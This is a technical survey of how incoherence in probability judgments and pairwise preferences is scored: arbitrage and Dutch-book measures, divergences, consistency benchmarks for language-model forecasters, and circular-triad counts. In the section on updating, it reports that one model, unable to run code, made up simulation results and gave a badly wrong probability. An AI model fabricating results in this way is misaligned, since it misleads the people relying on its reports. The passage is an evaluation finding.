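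Their follow-up, *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), considers three outcomes of which exactly one will occur. A bookmaker might price them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, or at 0.5 each. Both lists add up to 1.5 when they should add up to 1. With the unequal prices, the gambler does best to ignore the third outcome and sell tickets on the first two. The gambler collects 1.3 and pays out at most 1, for a profit of at least 0.3. This requires setting aside 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the rate of profit is 3/7. With equal prices, the gambler sells all three tickets and the rate is only 1/3.

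Hess and Levine replace the distance with a divergence, a measure of difference that need not be the same in both directions. Their main example is the binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a stated probability p and a coherent alternative c, it equals

c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

This is the extra surprise that someone who believed p should expect if the true probability were c. The incoherence score adds up the divergences for all the events and takes the coherent list with the smallest total. Here are the results for the strong circle and the two price lists:

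| Score | Circle, q = 0.9 | Prices 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | Prices 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit (total stake at most 1) | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Manhattan distance (each stake at most 1) | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rate of loss | 0.259 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Rate of profit | 2.333 | 0.429 | 0.333 |
| Binary KL divergence | 0.604 | 0.205 | 0.170 |

The circle is the worst case by most of the scores but the mildest by the rate of loss, because its high prices put a lot of the model's money at stake and the model loses a smaller share of it. The rate of profit and the divergence differ between the two price lists, while the other three scores are the same for both. A study that reports a betting loss therefore has to state how it limited the bets.

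### When a divergence is more useful

The divergence gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Gemini's 3% and 10% for the India–Pakistan question give an arbitrage profit of 0.035, and so would 50% and 57% for the same event, but the divergence is 0.022 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second. The extra weight seems right for rare events, since 10% is more than three times 3%. But the divergence becomes infinite in a perfect circle with q = 1, because every coherent list must allow at least one outcome that the model rules out. The arbitrage profit in that case is 1/3, and swapping c and p in the divergence formula keeps the score finite.

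A tester may want corrected probabilities as well as a score. Under the arbitrage profit, there are often many nearest coherent lists, because answers unrelated to the worst fault can move a little without changing the maximum. Hess and Levine prove that exactly one coherent list is nearest under their score, provided that some coherent list has a finite divergence. The correction depends on the direction of the divergence. For 3% and 10%, the original formula averages the log odds and gives 5.5%, while the swapped version averages the probabilities and gives 6.5%. Potyka and Thimm, in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs Using Inconsistency Measures*, also use the nearest distributions to bound the probabilities of other statements.

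Forecasting competitions give another reason to choose a particular divergence. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, is a penalty that forecasters minimise on average by reporting what they really believe. Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that every proper scoring rule has a matching divergence, and that the nearest coherent list of probabilities under this divergence gets a lower penalty than the incoherent list whatever happens. The penalty falls by at least the incoherence score.

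We can check this with the runners. For squared error, the matching divergence is squared distance, so the incoherence score at q = 0.9 is 3 × 0.233² = 0.163. If two of the three events occur, the stated probabilities get a penalty of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.83, and the corrected probabilities of 2/3 get a penalty of 0.667. The improvement is 0.163, which equals the guaranteed minimum. If only one event occurs, the improvement is larger, with the penalty falling from 1.63 to 1.

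*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) uses scoring rules to argue against betting scores. A Dutch book is a sure sign that someone's beliefs are worse guides to action than they need to be, but the size of the guaranteed loss doesn't measure how well those beliefs guide action. The paper proposes strictly proper scoring rules for both accuracy and practical value. Its argument is a good reason not to treat an arbitrage profit of 0.02 as twice as harmful in practice as one of 0.01. The profit still works as a test of coherence, since it is zero for coherent lists of probabilities and positive for all others.

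### A maximum can hide widespread faults

Arbitrage profit can make a model with one incoherent answer look worse than a model with ten. For example, if one model gives 60% for both yes and no on each of ten unrelated questions, its arbitrage profit is 0.10. If another model gives 62% for both on one of those questions and answers the other nine coherently, its arbitrage profit is 0.12. Fixing nine of the first model's ten incoherent answers would leave its score at 0.10.

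This happens because the bettor has a fixed total stake and puts all of it where the rate of profit is highest. Andrews and Sarkar observe the same thing for two stocks. When no question links them, their combined score is the larger of their separate scores.

The Manhattan distance counts every fault, giving 2.0 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. But it grows with the number of questions, and dividing by that number brings back the dilution problem of Thimm's measure. Reporting both the arbitrage profit and the share of small question groups that contain a fault would be more informative.

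### Answers that seem to play no part

Arbitrage profit fails one of the requirements listed earlier for a measure, that answers which play no part in any contradiction should not change the score. Suppose a model gives the incumbent a 60% chance of winning an election, the challenger 60%, and anyone else 40%. The first two answers contradict each other. The third is consistent with either of them alone, since 60% and 40% add up to 100%. It therefore doesn't belong to any minimal contradictory group, meaning a contradictory group that becomes coherent when we remove any one answer. Yet adding it raises the arbitrage profit from 0.1 to 0.2, because the three answers add up to 160%.

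De Bona and Finger prove that this problem is unavoidable. No measure can be zero for all coherent lists and no others, change continuously, and also be unaffected by answers outside the minimal contradictory groups. In a version of the election example, suppose the three answers are 50%, 50% and 40%. The first two are coherent and score zero, but all three together are incoherent and have a positive score. If the first two rise slightly, they contradict each other, so the third answer drops out of the minimal groups. A measure unaffected by that answer must then give all three the same score as the first two alone. But by continuity, if the rise is small enough, the score for the first two is still close to zero and the score for all three is still close to its old positive value, so the two scores can't be equal.

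*Practical Reasoning, Inconsistency and Modelling* (Finger, 2016) keeps the first two requirements and weakens the third. A repair widens the stated probabilities into ranges until some distribution fits, and a measure has to ignore only the answers that no minimal repair changes. Some minimal repairs of the election answers change the 40%, so a measure may count that answer, but it must still ignore an answer about tomorrow's weather, which would never need to change.

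### What happens when the tester adds questions

The arbitrage profit can't fall when the tester adds an event, because the bettor can choose not to bet on it. The profit stays the same if the model's probability for the new event matches the one given by the distribution behind the nearest coherent list.

Schervish and colleagues prove a related result for the rate of profit. They start with three outcomes whose prices add up to less than 1 and ask how to price a bet on the second outcome that is canceled if the first occurs. Setting this price with the usual formula for conditional probability, p₂/(p₂ + p₃), never raises the rate of profit, even though the prices in the formula are incoherent.

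De Bona and Staffel apply the same idea to learning. Someone assigns probability 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B without A", and 0.9 to B, and then learns that B is true. The starting beliefs are incoherent, so the standard updating rule doesn't cover them. Still, moving to 0.5 for A fits the earlier beliefs better than moving to 0.3. They explain this by favoring the updating plan that adds least to the sure loss a bettor could guarantee.

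### The cost of a full check and a ladder of cheaper ones

A computer can solve the linear program quickly if there are not too many atoms. The stock experiment has 4 atoms for one day and 256 for four days. Questions in ordinary language are harder because n logically independent claims have 2ⁿ atoms.

Finger uses the name probabilistic satisfiability for the general problem of deciding whether any distribution gives each of a set of logical formulas its stated probability. This is the NP-complete problem mentioned earlier. If such a distribution exists for n formulas, then there is one that uses at most n + 1 atoms, which serves as a short proof. Those atoms are hard to find because there are so many to choose from.

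Dragonevskiy avoids the full computation by restricting the bettor. A bettor at level k can use at most k propositions at a time, and only in combinations that match a known rule of inference. Level 2 covers an event and its negation, or two wordings of one claim. Level 3 adds conjunctions and simple if–then arguments. The score at each level is the largest distance to coherence within any permitted group. The score never falls from one level to the next, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when the bettor can use every proposition at once.

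For any fixed k, the work grows only polynomially with the number of questions. Thirty questions contain 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a triple of yes/no questions has at most eight atoms. The price of this saving is that some faults are invisible at the lower levels:

| Stated probabilities | Up to 2 events | Up to 3 events | Up to 4 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for an event and 55% for its negation | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
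| Stock example | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Three-option circle, q = 0.9 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Four candidates, one of whom must win, at 30% each | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |

The four candidates' chances add up to 120%, but any three add up to only 90%, which would be consistent if the fourth had a 10% chance. So a bettor has to trade all four tickets to guarantee a profit.

Dragonevskiy calls the levels degrees of "understanding" because no system with limited computing power can be fully coherent on every large set of claims. The mathematics doesn't depend on that name, though, and one could reasonably object that understanding takes more than consistent answers. Dragonevskiy also extends the theorem by Predd and colleagues to show that even a partial correction improves accuracy. Moving an incoherent list of probabilities to the nearest one that passes a given level, measured by straight-line distance,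 lowers its squared error whichever claims turn out to be true.

### Why an exhaustive test says more than a list of checks

Many consistency tests check a fixed list of rules. Andrews describes a 2025 benchmark by Paleka and colleagues that checks negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities, and also uses an arbitrage measure to score each violation. Passing such a test shows only that the model's answers satisfy the listed rules. A model that gives each of the four candidates a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of losing passes every negation check, even though the chances of winning add up to 120%. A tester could add a rule about totals, but would still not know whether other rules were missing.

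Hess and Levine describe the coherent set as a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, so a finite list of inequalities defines it completely. Writing out the whole list is difficult in general. For mixtures of rankings, for example, the three-option inequalities are no longer enough once there are six options.

The linear program doesn't require such a list because it searches every combination of bets at once. De Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, so a score of zero guarantees that at least one distribution fits all the answers. Andrews concludes that no further test of the same data could then reject the model as incoherent. The answer to a new question could still reveal incoherence. For example, someone who had asked about only three of the four candidates would have found none.

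## What betting-loss tests have found in language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied the full linear program to 365,100 answers from 15 models. Most other tests check small groups of related questions or single rules of probability.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

The experiment used 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks per date. The prompts for the 14 next-day events gave a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not its name.

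GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. On average, its answers could have been made coherent by moving no answer by more than about a fifth of a percentage point, though the profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199. On average, making its answers coherent would have required moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

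Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. The range is narrow partly because nobody can predict the next day's return very well, whereas a model could be perfectly coherent. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact curve would still average 0.205 on these 14 events.

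The rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation arises because incoherence itself adds to the Brier score. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues, if a set of answers allows an arbitrage profit of 0.2, correcting the incoherence lowers the average squared error by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, whatever the stock does. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. Much of the rest may arise simply because better models do better on both measures.

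### What makes the same model less coherent

Almost 95% of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar used for all their experiments with prompts. They chose it partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent, so other models may respond differently.

In a test with two stocks, the prompt showed both histories, and the model gave probabilities for each stock's 14 events and for the 16 combinations that pair one cell from each stock. Adding the questions about combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole baseline score. The model's answers were less coherent even on questions about one stock alone when the prompt included the other stock's history.

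A larger set of events gives the bettor more chances to profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set contained the four cells for one stock and four combinations of those cells with the other stock's. In the linked sets, the four combinations together made up one of the cells, so their probabilities had to add up to that cell's. In the dispersed sets, the combinations belonged to different cells, so this constraint didn't apply. The bettor's profit was 0.001 higher on the linked sets for two stocks, and a similar design for two days gave a difference of 0.002, so the logical links matter even when the number of questions stays the same.

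Results for longer horizons are harder to interpret. Questions that combined several days raised the profit, but so did some changes to the prompt's introduction. For example, the model answered next-day questions more coherently when the prompt mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. In another test, Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, which they could score immediately because the score doesn't depend on what the stock does. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, almost four times the baseline but with no clear trend.

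Giving the model more information had mixed effects on the profit. Providing the share of past returns in each cell lowered it, but telling the model to count those returns itself raised it sharply. Perhaps the provided shares gave the model the same starting point in every session, while counting let it make different mistakes in different sessions. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

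At least six of the seven notes that had little or nothing to do with the forecast raised the profit, including remarks about coffee, anxiety and a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Some notes raised the incoherence tenfold.

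The same note in every session can make the answers inconsistent by pulling them all towards the same value. If the gut feeling pulls each answer 5% of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of the four cells, which should add up to 1, add up to 0.95 + 0.05 × 2.8 = 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each cell then keeps 0.0225, about ten times the baseline profit. A model could in principle treat optimism about a stock as evidence that it will rise, but it should then raise some probabilities and lower others so that the total stays at 1.

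### Asking together and asking again

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions in one response, which is unsurprising because it could choose probabilities for the four cells and get the other ten by addition. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) argues more generally that a model that sees all the candidates together can make its confidence scores coherent "via simple arithmetic", so the test no longer shows whether its separate judgments are consistent.

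Asking related questions in the same session doesn't always make a model's answers more consistent. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the profit, but pairing events with weaker logical relations raised it. Filbry and colleagues saw a large drop in violations within one dialogue. They used 30 scenarios to test whether probabilities added up to one, respected order and stayed the same under rewording. In separate chats, more than half the scenarios failed for almost every combination of model and rule. In one dialogue, failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model.

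*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is an apparent exception. It evaluates models on prediction-market events and reports excellent consistency for most of the models. The results above may explain why. Its checks compare the probabilities of different outcomes of the same event, and the design suggests that the models gave those probabilities together. If they did, we should expect high scores.

Averaging repeated answers did little for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers hardly varied, but it helped more in a system with more variable answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a web search tool on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark. For an event and its negation, the squared error in the sum of the probabilities was 0.047, a typical miss of about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes, it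 was 0.224, or about 47 points. Averaging ten runs cut violations of these sum rules by 42% and of order by 53%. A model trained to reconcile the answers cut these violations by more than 80%.

Those gaps are far larger than GPT-OSS-120B's on stocks, but the comparison isn't fair. Every stock session started from the same 60 returns, while web search could bring up different articles for each question. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from different evidence, though users would still receive forecasts that couldn't all be right.

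### Ten checks on ordinary forecasting questions

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built an automatic test from questions about politics, business and other news. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They used GPT-4o to turn these into tuples, small groups of questions with a known logical relation, such as P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q".

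Combining questions at random would pair unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value and the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A language model therefore scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. Another pass removed combinations whose wording didn't match the intended logic. The tested models then answered every question separately. Most were tested on 500 combinations for each of ten checks.

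The arbitrage metric imagines a bettor trading with an automatic market maker, a program that changes its price with every trade. Moving the price of an event from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The score is the largest total the bettor can guarantee on the tuple. If the model gives f for an event and g for its negation, this comes to

score = −2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

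Answers of 50% and 60%, which add up to ten points more than 100%, score about 0.01, while answers of 50% and 51% score 0.0001. A gap from 100% that is ten times as large therefore raises the score about a hundredfold, whereas the arbitrage profit in the stock experiment grows in direct proportion to the gap. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057 because the metric gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

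For tuples without conditional questions, the metric is the binary KL divergence from the previous section, by the same minimax argument used there for the arbitrage profit. The bigger difference from Andrews and Sarkar's method is that Paleka and colleagues score one tuple at a time against one rule, so their test has the limits of any fixed list of checks.

Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as a failure if it scores at least 0.01, which is a lenient threshold. Gemini's 50% and 55% for the 2028 election score 0.0025 and would pass, although Filbry and colleagues count them as a violation. The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and shows how closely each check's average score followed the Brier score across models. "Sites" means questions from the two forecasting sites, and "news" means those generated from articles.

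| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | o1-mini failures, sites / news | Correlation with Brier score, sites / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of P are equal | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| And-or | P + Q = "P and Q" + "P or Q" | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
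| And | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × "Q given P" = "P and Q" | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | the same rule with three events | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of P given Q and P given "not Q" | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

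The correlations with accuracy differ a lot between checks, plausibly because we are unlikely to learn much about a model's forecasts from a check it can pass by always giving the same answer. A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, failing only "but" and the two conditional checks. On the news questions, these three have the highest correlations with accuracy. On the questions from forecasting sites, the two conditional checks still have the highest correlations, and "but" ranks lower.

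Averaged over all ten checks, the arbitrage metric correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on one set and 0.49 on the other. A second metric correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. It compares each violation with the error we would expect from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by random sampling. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore predicted forecasting accuracy somewhat better than general ability did, but with only about a dozen forecasters, the smaller correlations could be due to chance.

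Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers with the bettor's corrected prices. This made the answers more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not on the others, and did not reliably make them more accurate. The result does not contradict the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees an improvement only for the tuple as a whole.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second probability can't be higher than the first, and the nearest coherent answers are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this correction reduces the total squared error but moves the first answer from the correct 40% to 45%.

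All the models in this study date from 2024. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) later ran the same checks on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Its average arbitrage scores were 0.043 for negation, 0.030 for paraphrase and 0.010 for consequence. On these checks, o1-mini had scored about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.03, though possibly on different questions. Training Qwen on forecasting outcomes lowered its overall score by 15% but made its negation score 46% worse.

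### A pull towards the middle

A milder version of the always-50% model appears in earlier work. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England and half politics and society. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

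Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term did not, and sums with two extra were even further from zero. Human judgments show the same pattern. The larger models in each family came closer to zero, but none was perfectly coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the result with a prior expectation centred on one half. If the true belief is θ and the prior has strength β, the average answer is

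(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so each answer moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5. The added 0.1 cancels only when there are as many plus terms as minus terms. A model that shrank its probabilities this way would give each of four equally likely candidates 30% instead of 25%, as in the previous section's example of an error that negation checks miss.

A pull towards the middle can't fully explain the failures of later models. It wouldn't cause failures on the and-or check, but o1-mini failed that check about as often as the "but" check. Random sampling also explains GPT-OSS-120B's failures poorly, since its answers hardly changed between passes.

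### When the deciding fact is not stated

Recent models do well on the simplest rules, so Potash tested the law of total probability on facts that the models had to infer. In one item, three newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives the papers' track records, but the model has to judge which papers are careful. The correct probability that one of the papers is careful is 0.258.

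Each of the seven models answered 1,590 prompts. The table shows the average gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers. The persistent gap is the part that remains across rewordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
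| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two best models missed by less than two percentage points on average. DeepSeek's persistent gap exceeds its average gap because the persistent gap gives more weight to large errors, and DeepSeek was nearly exact on most items but far off on a few. When the prompt stated every number in a simple problem, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent. The largest gaps came from claims with several parts and evidence described only in words, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80.

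Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and a model's answers were no more coherent when a change in a question's wording led it to reason for longer.

In every model, direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had at least twice the average error of those with gaps below 0.1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. You also can't tell from the gap which estimate to trust. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the answer implied by the parts was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

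### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule determines how much a probability should change given new evidence. Filbry and colleagues used two games to test whether a language model follows it. In a version of Twenty Questions, they compared the model's beliefs with the results of applying Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was. In the other game, the model identified an invented protein from experiments with known error rates, so the correct probabilities didn't depend on the model's estimates.

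Without reasoning, the models drifted away from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. They ended up assigning the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a perfect Bayesian reasoner would. In one protein problem, a Gemma 4 model gave the two leading candidates probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357, when the correct values were 0.967 and 0.033. With reasoning, it got both exactly right.

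This doesn't contradict Potash's result on reasoning length. Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while all of Potash's models reasoned to some extent. Filbry and colleagues also put all the evidence in one prompt, so their models had no separate sessions to reconcile.

A harder version of the protein game had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a computer simulation but had no way to run one, so it made up the results. It gave one candidate 0.847 when the correct value was about 0.261. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266.

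Other studies summarize how a model updates its beliefs with a single number, which can hide large errors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between a model's changes in log-odds and the changes its own likelihoods require. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would get a perfect score. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether the starting belief predicts the direction of the change, which should be impossible for a Bayesian. A model that becomes more confident whenever it starts above 50% fails this test, but one that ignores all evidence passes because its beliefs never change.

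### Few tests of beliefs about values

Most of these studies use questions about future events or invented puzzles, but some recent work goes beyond forecasting. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration did not fix this. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether a model's decisions match its stated probabilities. It notes that a model could act faithfully on its beliefs even if those beliefs break the laws of probability.

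None of these studies measures a betting loss for beliefs about right and wrong. Moore and colleagues asked about subjects like euthanasia, but they measured how well the answers agreed rather than whether a set of probabilities was coherent. The linear program could work even though nobody can settle a bet on whether euthanasia is wrong, because it doesn't require bets to be settled, as the stock questions ten years ahead show. It requires only the logical relations among the claims, such as that euthanasia can't be both always wrong and sometimes permissible. A tester could therefore use the same method on moral claims, provided that a probability for such a claim means something and that people agree on how the claims are related.

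## Scoring preferences by counting cycles and pricing them

Testers usually observe a model's preferences as choices between two options, without probabilities. The oldest scores count how often these choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Others measure how far the choices are from a consistent ranking, or how much money a trader could make by exploiting the cycles.

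### Counting circular triads

Suppose a model compares every pair of n options once and has to pick one each time. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are groups of three options where the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The count needs only the number of wins of each option. In a group of three without a circle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with aᵢ wins does this in C(aᵢ, 2) = aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2 groups, one for each pair of options it beats. There are C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups in all, so the number of circular triads is

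d = C(n, 3) − sum over options of C(aᵢ, 2).

*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) proves that d, the number of circular triads, is largest when wins are spread as evenly as possible among the options. If one option has at least two more wins than another, moving a win from the first to the second raises d. The maximum is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 − d/maximum, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when d is at its maximum.

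Suppose a model compares five options in pairs and follows the ranking A, B, C, D, E in nine of its ten choices, but picks E over A. A and B then have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. Counting the pairs of options that each option beats gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. There are ten groups of three, so the number of cycles is d = 10 − 7 = 3: A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E. The maximum for five options is 5, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

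If the one odd choice is C over A instead, then A, B and C have three wins each, D has one and E has none. The sum is 9, which leaves one circle, and the coefficient rises to 0.8. A single choice against the ranking lowers the coefficient more when its two options are further apart.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an extreme example of this with 102 options, where reversing a single choice can produce one circle or 100. They argue that a positive count is therefore a poor guide to how close a chooser is to being transitive. One could reply that preferring the worst option to the best is a bigger fault than swapping two near neighbours. But then the count measures how serious the faults are, and it can't also measure how many there are.

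### Reversing choices, dropping them, and longer cycles

Patrick Slater's index, from 1961, is the smallest number of choices we would have to reverse to get a ranking. It is 1 in both five-option cases. Graph theorists call this number the size of the minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. Removing and reversing give the same number because, if we remove as few choices as possible, each removed choice must contradict the ranking that fits the rest. Otherwise we could have kept it. Reversing that choice therefore makes it agree with the ranking.

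Mass et al. (1995) call the rankings that Slater's procedure finds "nearest adjoining orders". A set of choices can have several. Three options in a cycle have three, because reversing any one of the choices removes the cycle. So the index gives the minimum number of choices to reverse, but often doesn't determine which ones.

Computing the index is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. *On the Boolean dimension of a graph and other related parameters* (2021) credits the proof to Alon in 2006 and independently to Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo in 2007. The index can still be computed exactly for small tests. A method that works through every subset of the options handles about a million subsets for 20 options, which is easy for a computer, but each further option doubles that number.

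Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to count the fewest observations that we must drop to make the rest consistent. With one answer per pair, this count equals Slater's index. With repeated answers, it includes random scatter as well as circularity, so a weak cycle can score worse than a strong one. Suppose a model answers each pair in the three-option example 20 times, in exact proportion to its probabilities. At q = 0.9, the best ranking fits 18 answers on each of two pairs and 2 on the third, so we must drop 22 of the 60. At q = 0.6 we must drop 28, and for coin flips 30.

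If the model has compared every pair of options and picked a winner each time, any longer cycle guarantees at least one circular triad, so the triad count will be above zero. To see why, suppose the shortest cycle has more than three options and starts with A over B and B over C. If the model chose C over A, then A, B and C form a shorter cycle. If it chose A over C, leaving out B gives a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the shortest cycle must be a triad.

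The guarantee fails when some comparisons are missing. If the model chose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but never compared A with C or B with D, the choices form a cycle even though no three options have all been compared with each other. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to argue for a more general score, which is the share of random samples of K options that contain no cycle of any length.

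Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, look for strongly connected components, groups in which a chain of preferences leads from every option to every other and back. They then report the share of options that belong to such a group. An ordinary algorithm finds the groups in time proportional to the number of options and comparisons, so this score avoids the difficulty of Slater's index. The price is that a single choice can have a very large effect, as the first column shows:

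| Score | Ranking, except E over A | Ranking, except C over A | Each option beats the next two in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular triads | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coefficient of consistence | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fewest choices to reverse | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four-option samples without a cycle | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Options that lie on a cycle | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Ties are also a problem because the classic formula assumes there are none. Yu and colleagues record a tie when the model's answer changes with the order of the options, which is a sensible way to keep position bias from creating false cycles. Kułakowski gives an example of how ties break the formula, with four options in which one option beats another, a third beats the fourth, and every other pair is a tie. All four groups of three are inconsistent by Kułakowski's definition, but the formula puts the maximum at two, so the coefficient would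 be 1 − 4/2 = −1.

It is also debatable whether a group with ties is inconsistent. Both papers count it as a fault if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. But someone who can't taste a one-gram difference in the sugar in their tea, but can taste a two-gram difference, would answer this way.

### What random choices score

A chooser who flips a coin for each pair puts any three options in a circle with probability 1/4, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. The expected number of circular triads is therefore C(n, 3)/4. Dividing this by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives an average coefficient of 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. Coin flips average 0.75 with three options, 0.5 with five and about 0.14 with 21. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore above the chance average only when there are more than five options, and far above it when there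 are 21.

The coefficient is easy to misread because random choice scores above zero on average. In Kendall and Babington Smith's own example, a dog chose between six foods in pairs. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one, according to the data reproduced in the manual for the University of Tübingen's statistical software. The choices contain five circular triads out of a possible eight, which gives a coefficient of 0.375, exactly the average for random choice.

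The dog looks more consistent by Slater's index. Four of the five circles contain its choice of apple over meat. Reversing that choice leaves only the circle of biscuit, pear and cheese, so two reversals are enough and 13 of the 15 choices fit a ranking. This result also needs a comparison with chance, because even random choices will fit one of the 720 possible rankings of six foods fairly well.

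The usual significance test asks whether there are fewer circles than coin flips would produce. Passing it shows that the choices aren't random, which is much weaker than showing that they come from a ranking. A test with only five options can't show even that, because 120 of the 1,024 ways to answer its ten comparisons fit a ranking, so coin flips produce a perfect coefficient 12% of the time. With six options, they do so 2% of the time.

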